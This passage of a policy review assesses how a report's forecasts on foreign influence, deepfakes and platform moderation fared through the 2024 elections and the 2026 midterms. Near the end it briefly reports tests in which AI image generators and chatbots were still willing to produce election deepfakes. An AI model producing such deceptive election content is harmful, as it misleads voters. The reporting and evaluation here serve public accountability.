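WhatsApp has tried to slow the spread of messages by limiting forwarding. Once people have forwarded a message five times in sequence, users can send it to only one chat at a time. A 2019 study of early limits in Brazil and India found that they delayed highly viral disinformation in public groups but didn't stop it. In 2022, WhatsApp raised the maximum group size to 1,024 people. Telegram and Viber set no forwarding limits. Enforcement does seem to make operatives' work harder. One Indian consultant said WhatsApp had noticed that they were creating groups automatically, and campaigns there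 switched to adding numbers to existing groups by hand.

Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues relied heavily on people who make a living from political persuasion and may exaggerate how well it works. Their study supports the report's emphasis on distribution, but it also shows the limits of the report's remedy, because extra moderators cannot review messages that only the recipients can read. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026), with the Center's support, still described private messaging platforms as "significant vectors for disinformation."

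### Russia, Iran and China

The report relied on Microsoft's threat analysts for its forecasts about foreign operations. They thought 2024 might be the first presidential election in which several authoritarian states tried to influence the outcome at once. Russia and Iran did try. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published regular updates before the vote. By October the agencies judged that Russia preferred Trump, Iran preferred Harris, and China was not trying to influence the presidential race, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024).

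Russia was the most active of the three. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) describes how the state broadcaster RT used networks of American and other Western personalities to spread its messages, while other Russian organizations ran websites that posed as real news outlets. That month, the Justice Department seized 32 web domains belonging to Doppelgänger, an operation the NYU Stern report had described as running cloned news sites in Europe.

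Iran made a greater effort than in earlier elections. The report had played it down, saying it had fewer resources and had not yet asserted itself. Iranian hackers broke into Trump's campaign and tried to leak stolen documents, but several major news organizations that received them chose not to publish them. China's activity was closer to the forecast. It worked against particular candidates in lower-level races, much as it had in 2022, and its accounts tried on a small scale to stir up Americans on divisive issues.

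Of the three countries, Russia produced the most AI content related to the election, in text, images, audio and video, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). Iran used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. Pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures, though the agencies did not link these to any operation aimed at election results. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that an ODNI official called AI an accelerant and "not yet a revolutionary influence tool."

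Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's center, had told the report's authors that any Russian "October surprise" deepfake would probably use AI not yet on the market. The best-known Russian fabrications were cruder. Russian operatives staged a video in which a woman claimed that Harris had hit her with a car. They also made up material accusing Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of crimes earlier in his career. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) mentions several signs of manipulation in that material but does not say that AI produced it.

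Later that month, a fake video showed someone in Pennsylvania destroying mail ballots marked for Trump. Federal agencies attributed it to Russia. Cyabra, a firm that tracks disinformation, said an X account with 117,000 followers helped it spread, and X said it had acted against many accounts that shared it. This kind of fake depended more on a popular account to share it than on the latest AI model.

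The US intelligence updates describe what foreign governments did but do not estimate how many Americans they persuaded. Researchers found no link between exposure to Russian accounts in 2016 and changes in voters' attitudes or behavior, and no comparable study has shown a different result for 2024. The report called domestic falsehood the bigger problem, and nothing US intelligence published about foreign posts in 2024 suggests they reached an audience as large as Musk's.

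### Romania's annulled election

Romania is harder to dismiss, because its Constitutional Court canceled a presidential election partly over activity on social media. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate critical of NATO whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The court ordered a recount, then confirmed the result on December 2. The president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign on December 4, and the court annulled the whole election on December 6, two days before the runoff.

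The result, the recount and the declaration of zero spending are on record, but the account of an organized operation comes mainly from the intelligence documents. They describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, one supporter who paid TikTok users $381,000 to promote Georgescu, and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The intelligence services said the methods resembled those of a state and described Russia as hostile to Romania, but the documents they released did not show that Russia had directed the TikTok campaign. Russia denied involvement.

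Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate, had paid for a TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to promote him. If Snoop's account is right, at least some of what looked like a foreign operation was domestic, and may have helped him by accident.

The court referred to undeclared funding and the nontransparent use of digital technology and AI. But the intelligence documents mostly described ways of distributing content, through coordinated accounts and paid influencers. This partly supports the NYU researchers' worry about TikTok's recommendations, though they were worried about AI-made videos and Georgescu's rise did not depend on any famous deepfake. On December 17, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over the election,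 which is not a finding that the company broke the law.

Nobody has established how many votes the campaign moved. Many Romanians were angry at the established parties and had their own reasons to choose an outsider. The annulment also did harm, because it discarded millions of valid votes on evidence the public could only partly examine. Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate who would have faced Georgescu in the runoff, condemned it too.

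### The crisis that did not come

The report's worst scenario for the United States was that Trump would lose, call the result rigged and set off something like the attack on the Capitol. It urged platforms to prepare for that. Trump won instead, Harris conceded the next day, and Congress certified the result on January 6, 2025, without disruption.

False claims of fraud circulated up to the vote. In Pennsylvania, for example, some X users presented routine checks on incomplete registration forms as election interference. After Trump won, the people who had spread these claims had little reason to continue.

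Foreign governments had also prepared for a dispute. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024) warned that they might encourage violent protests once voting ended, and noted that a Russian military intelligence unit had tried in January to recruit an American to organize demonstrations. On Election Day, polling places in several states received hoax bomb threats, many of which the FBI said appeared to come from Russian email domains. But no serious dispute over the presidential result followed.

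The calm is therefore weak evidence against the report's forecast, which depended on Trump losing, and weak evidence that the platforms could have coped if he had. In 2020, when they last faced a defeated president who refused to accept the result, Meta's elections team was at least five times as large as it was two years later.

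## What did the report recommend, and what became of it?

Barrett and colleagues ended the report with ten recommendations, five for technology companies and five for governments. They called these "modest steps" and admitted that they had begun proposing some of them years earlier, with little result. By late 2026, the largest companies and the federal government had moved away from many of the recommendations. Labeling of AI content had progressed further, partly because California now required it.

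### Moderators, fact-checkers and crisis plans

The report urged platforms to double or even triple their number of content moderators and to employ them all directly. Platforms outsource much of this work to vendors in low-wage countries. Barrett and colleagues argued that outsourcing lets a company avoid responsibility for training and supervising moderators. They also wanted moderators who knew the language and culture of each market. But they cited no study comparing direct employees with contractors, and did not explain why doubling or tripling the number would be right.

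The report also recommended that platforms pay for more outside fact-checkers. Unlike moderators, who apply a platform's rules to posts, fact-checkers are reporters who interview people and read documents to find out whether a claim is true. The report cited research in which fact-checks helped people tell truth from falsehood. Meta was then funding more than 90 fact-checking groups around the world, and X was funding none. The report praised Meta's funding but recommended that it stop exempting politicians from fact-checking.

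In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States. He said Meta's complex moderation systems made too many mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. He also called the fact-checkers politically biased and described the recent elections as a "cultural tipping point" toward prioritizing speech. PolitiFact pointed out that the program did not remove posts. However, Meta did show posts less often after fact-checkers rated them false, so a user could still reasonably complain of losing an audience.

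Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and co-founded the International Fact-Checking Network, rejected the charge of bias. In OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025), he said participants had signed a code requiring them to be transparent and nonpartisan. Signing a code doesn't show whether they chose claims to check fairly, and Meta's partners, including PolitiFact, had money at stake. FIRE, a free-speech group, welcomed Meta's changes and said they closely matched its recommendations.

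The loss may be smaller than the report's argument implies. One expert told PolitiFact that Meta's program had not been "particularly effective," because it was small and a fact-check could appear days after a falsehood had gone viral. That criticism is about as good a reason to expand the program as to end it. According to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), new fact-check labels stopped in the United States on April 7, 2025, and user-written notes began to replace them. Meta was still using certified fact-checkers in other countries early that year.

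Meta also narrowed its automated filtering to focus on illegal content and the most serious violations. For anything else, it would generally wait for a user report. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, reported in *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) that by October 2026 platforms more widely had scaled back fact-checking and trust and safety teams in favor of crowdsourced and automated systems. ISD acknowledges that these systems can handle far more content than people can, but calls relying mainly on them during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition."

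The third recommendation was to label or remove claims that the 2020 election was rigged, and to plan for a crisis like the attack on the Capitol. A platform would need extra people ready, from top executives to moderators, and a way to make its algorithms favor reliable news over conspiracy theories. It should also check whether its features for forming groups and recruiting members were safe.

Barrett and colleagues wanted YouTube to restore its ban on false claims about past elections, but YouTube moved further from that policy. In September 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, told Jim Jordan's House committee that creators banned under YouTube's old rules on elections and COVID-19 could apply to return. Days later, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account in January 2021. Meta had settled a similar suit for $25 million, and after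 these payments a platform would have good reason to hesitate before suspending a president again.

### Changes to how posts spread

The report recommended that platforms make design changes to slow the spread of falsehoods and keep those changes in place after the election. One change concerned resharing. If a woman posts a claim, her brother shares it, and his friend shares it from him, the friend's post is a reshare of a reshare. Leaked Meta research found that users viewing such a post were four times as likely to be seeing misinformation as when they viewed links or photos in their feed generally.

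That is a ratio, so its importance depends on how common misinformation is. If 1% of ordinary posts were false, 4% of these reshares would be, and a strict limit would mostly block posts that were not false. Barrett and colleagues were therefore cautious, asking companies to monitor resharing during elections with the aim of restricting it, and to keep any limits that worked.

An experiment from the 2020 election gives some idea of what a limit could achieve. Academics working with Meta removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news afterward, and the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes.

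"Circuit breakers" would work like the automatic pauses that stock exchanges impose during a panic. When a post began spreading unusually fast, the platform's algorithm would briefly stop recommending it while staff checked what it was and whether the source was reputable. For a few subjects on which a falsehood could do serious harm, they would also check whether the post was accurate. The platform could then release the post or act against it. The report quotes Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who had written that a pause would allow time for this check. Circuit breakers would work only if the platform had enough staff to do the checking.

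The report also recommended interstitial warnings, which cover a post until the user clicks through them. Researchers at Princeton and Cornell had found that people notice these warnings and sometimes change their behavior in response, but rarely notice small labels below a post. X already used a mild version, a pop-up asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it.

The most drastic proposal was for provably false content, such as the claim that Biden was not legitimately elected in 2020. Platforms would remove it from feeds and keep a copy in a separate area, marked with something like a red diagonal stripe, where nobody could share, like or comment on it. The report argued that this would not be complete censorship, since people could still look the material up.

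The free-speech objection is strongest here. A post that nobody can share loses most of its audience, and someone at the company has to decide what counts as proven. Zuckerberg's point about error rates applies, because a small percentage of mistakes across billions of posts would silence many people who had said something true. The report's example is easy to judge because courts and recounts had confirmed Biden's win, but claims made in the first hours after a vote often can't be settled quickly. Limits on resharing largely avoid the problem because they apply whether a post is true or false.

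None of the major platforms is known to have built such an archive, but interest in design continued. Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026), in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*, argue that a company should examine how its product spreads information before it decides which claims to ban, because the same falsehood moves differently through a video feed, a network of friends, a private chat and a livestream. They would also look at how a platform establishes users' credibility and lets them make money from attention. On this view, the report was right to look beyond removing content, but a single list of changes for every platform is too general.

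### Labels and the Munich accord

The report recommended that AI companies label all AI-generated text, audio and images and adopt the C2PA standard for content provenance, which Microsoft, Adobe, Google and Meta already supported. Under C2PA, the camera, AI tool or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, so anyone with suitable software can see whether someone has tampered with either. The report also recommended that device makers build the standard into cameras and phones.

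A screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and many sites remove it when a user uploads a file, so a missing record doesn't show whether an image is real or fake. Plain text is even harder to label because anyone can copy the words without the label.

The report also proposed a clearinghouse modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Companies in GIFCT share digital fingerprints of terrorist material, so once one company identifies a video, the others can recognize copies. Deepfakes would be harder to handle this way because companies would first have to agree on which ones were deceptive and which were satire, and an edited copy may no longer match the fingerprint.

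On February 16, 2024, technology companies announced an agreement at the Munich Security Conference that overlapped with some of these recommendations. They promised to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The number of signatories grew from 20 companies to 27, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* does not list Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator.

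The signers made eight commitments, including developing tools such as watermarks, assessing their models for election risks, detecting and responding to deceptive content, and telling the public what they were doing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the promises "entirely unenforceable" and noted that they included no way to measure progress. Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not yet seen enough concrete action.

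The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared what the 27 companies had reported about their own progress. The companies could report by answering a letter from Senator Mark Warner, providing an update for the accord's website or responding to a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% answered Warner, but fewer than half used each of the other two options. Across all three, companies addressed an average of about two-thirds of the eight commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded every time.

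The answers varied in detail. Google described specific projects, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, while X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation. The Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it, because the accord gave outsiders no right to audit the signers. A company that did a great deal but wrote little about it would therefore score worse than one that did less but wrote more.

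California has since made part of the recommendation compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires large AI companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free tools for detecting synthetic media. A later amendment extends duties to large platforms in 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones in 2028. The duties for camera and phone makers are close to what the report recommended for hardware companies.

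Labels help only if something reads them, and Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots were still not checking for them after the law took effect. Visible watermarks were not reliable either. Google's Gemini had stopped adding them to its images by October, according to Ahmed (2026) in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) wrote in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that the Brennan Center retested six image generators that month and only one company showed real safety improvements. ChatGPT had switched to cartoons when users asked for scenes of election fraud.

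### Old laws and new ones

Barrett and colleagues expected nothing from Congress before the 2024 election, so they asked agencies to use existing laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which they had not named, did so the same month the report came out. It ruled that a 1991 law restricting robocalls that use an "artificial" voice also covers voices cloned with AI, so callers need the consent of the person they are calling. The ruling came about two weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire.

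New Hampshire brought criminal charges against Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His defense argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025. The Federal Election Commission, one of the agencies on the report's list, declined in September 2024 to write new rules on AI. It said that an existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied regardless of the technology used.

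States acted faster, and by 2025 more than half had laws on election deepfakes. Most of these laws require a label or prohibit deceptive fakes for a period before the vote. California's laws faced the most serious legal trouble. Christopher Kohls, whose parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice spread widely on X, sued over two of them. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of one, which prohibited distributing deceptive election content. It allowed labeled parody, but the required text would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025, the judge struck that law down under the First Amendment. He also struck down the other law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what users post.

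Minnesota's law fared better at first. In 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block it but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The court held that Kohls lacked standing because the law did not cover his parodies, and that a state legislator who had joined the suit had waited too long. X brought its own challenge that year. The California rulings suggest that a law covering political deception generally is at much greater legal risk than the FCC's narrow rule about phone calls.

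The report's recommendation on election workers also relied on the states. By early 2024, fifteen states had passed laws to protect these workers, and 15 more had introduced bills. The report called for tougher penalties that took account of coordinated campaigns, and for measures against doxxing (publishing someone's home address or other personal details). It argued that prosecuting online threats might prevent violence offline, but offered no data on whether the new laws had deterred anyone.

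### Oversight and transparency

For the longer term, the report recommended that Congress give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the money, staff and authority to supervise digital companies, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises stock markets. A more ambitious option was a new agency, which two Senate bills would have created. The report also backed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill to give approved researchers access to platforms' data. As of October 2026, ISD found that the United States still had no framework requiring platforms to disclose such information or assess their risks.

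The plan to give the FTC more power over platforms carries a risk, because the agency could press them to moderate less as easily as to moderate more. In February 2025, under a chair chosen by Trump, the FTC opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and invited complaints from people whom platforms had banned or demoted.

Europe already had a law of the kind the report recommended. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess the risks they pose to elections and share data with approved researchers. The European Commission opened a case against X under the act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the law. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was verified, that its ad archive was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to data. The Commission had not yet decided the parts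 of the case about illegal content and disinformation, which are closer to the report's main concern.

American officials condemned the fine as an attack on free speech. Later that month, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

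### Research and federal election security

Finally, the report recommended that Congress fund more research on technology and elections, and give universities and public agencies the computing power to test large AI models themselves. Instead, much of the existing research capacity disappeared. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had studied false claims in the 2020 election, lost most of its staff in 2024. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation, which the report had recommended strengthening, canceled grants for research on misinformation.

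In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case about the Biden administration's contacts with platforms, that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. They had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own decisions, had probably caused the limits on their posts, or that the same thing was likely to happen again. The ruling removed an order restricting officials' contacts with the companies, but the Court did not say when persuasion becomes illegal coercion.

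The ruling protected these contacts only as long as an administration wanted them. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against federal involvement in what it called censorship. In the following months, his administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and announced plans to wind down the intelligence center that had coordinated the 2024 public warnings about Russia and Iran. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government cut thousands of workers whose jobs included election security.

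The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems, lost about 1,000 employees. The administration also took $10 million from two cybersecurity programs, one of which served state and local election officials, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). Several secretaries of state said that CISA no longer offered services such as penetration tests, in which security testers try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 for that work.

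### Preparing for the 2026 midterms

CISA published its plan for the midterms on September 24, 2026, 40 days before the vote and more than a month after its promised date. The 13-page document covered dangers like hacked voter databases and bomb threats but named no specific threat from Russia, Iran or China. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Nevada's Democratic secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, called it a "nice effort" but complained that it had come only five weeks before the election. His Republican counterpart in West Virginia, Kris Warner, said some of CISA's help to his state had never stopped. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day, but officials said the cuts had left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

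Members of Congress pressured the companies, though they had no new law to enforce. In August, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, led a group of 18 lawmakers who wrote to Zuckerberg about Meta's weaker election safeguards (Graham, 2026, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards*). In October, senior Democrats asked social media companies and AI developers to do more against false voting information, foreign influence and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*).

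Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok outlines US election preparations* that TikTok publicized its preparations that month and stressed the app's security and reliability. These were also the first US elections in which every major social media platform had built-in AI, including chatbots, image generators and moderation tools. ISD found that companies had launched some of these features only months before the vote and disclosed little about how they tested them or how far AI had replaced human reviewers. Outside researchers had little or no access to the systems.

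In 2024, CISA ran a war room on Election Day to exchange information with state and local officials, and updated reporters every few hours. In 2026 it would be "largely absent," according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) reported on November 3, the day of the vote, that the leading AI companies had opened their own election war rooms.
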